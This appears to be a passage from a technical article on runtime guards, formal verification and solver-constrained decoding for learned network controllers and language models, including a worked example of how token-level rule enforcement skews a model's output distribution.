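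The guard cannot detect other faults because each output is legal on its own. An allocation of 29 units looks wrong only when compared with the allocation in a neighbouring state, and a small cut in the sending rate looks wrong only as part of a long run of similar cuts. A solver examines these neighbouring states and runs of cuts. A trigger based on tests can also miss cases. The original learned index replaced a model with a conventional index structure if its error on any stored key was too large, but Tan and colleagues note that this left the predictions for absent keys unbounded.

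Repeatedly switching between the model and a guard can itself hurt performance. Without a guard, the controller on the toy link with a capacity of 10 settles at a rate near 11.8, which fills the link and loses 15% of the traffic. If a guard halves the rate whenever loss exceeds 10% and then returns control to the model, the rate cycles through about 6.3, 8.2, 10.6 and 12.6. Loss falls to 8.5%, but the sender uses only 86% of the link, and its rate doubles and halves every four decisions.

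Rotman and colleagues reduce needless switching to the fallback by requiring several suspicious readings in a row, which also delays the response to a real problem. A guard can create situations absent from training, because the model's recent history then includes the fallback's decisions. A proof about runs therefore has to cover the model, the guard and the fallback together. Verification is still useful alongside a guard, since counterexamples show where triggers are needed and proofs can show which ones are unnecessary.

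### Use in production

The published studies name no operator that requires such a proof before a learned model goes live. Companies rarely publish their release procedures, so some may require one privately. Tan, Zhu and Guo worked at ByteDance, but they ran their experiment on a laptop with artificial data. They describe neural network verification as already in practical use, citing aircraft collision avoidance, yet the models that Katz and colleagues verified for that task were prototypes.

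The published work closest to live systems searches for bad cases, as in the study of a public cloud's virtual machine allocator. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* also covers protection at run time.

### Language models

Exact solvers cannot handle a language model with billions of weights, so the practical way to get a guarantee is to enforce the rules on the model's output. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) presents NetNomos, which does this while the model generates text. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Before each choice, an SMT solver finds which tokens are valid given the rules and the text so far, and the model picks from those.

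Suppose a model has to write three whole percentages that add up to 100, one for each tunnel, and has written 60 for the first, so the second can be at most 40. The solver can let the model write a 5, since 5 is a valid percentage, but must then stop it from adding a 0. If the solver always finishes and correctly allows or blocks each token, every completed answer satisfies the rules. An operator can change the rules without retraining the model, but the solver has to run for each token.

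The guarantee covers only what the rules express. A split of 60, 5 and 35 adds up correctly but may still overload a link. NetNomos also learns its rules in an earlier step, so, like other generated specifications, they can inherit mistakes from the data.

The paper reports that its enforcement preserves the statistical patterns the model has learned, but blocking tokens one at a time does not ensure this in general. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with A and 10% with B, and that 1% of the A answers and all of the B answers obey the rules. Only about 8% of the model's valid answers then start with A. A solver that blocks only dead ends would still let the model start with A 90% of the time, because a valid continuation exists, and would then force it into answers it would rarely have given.
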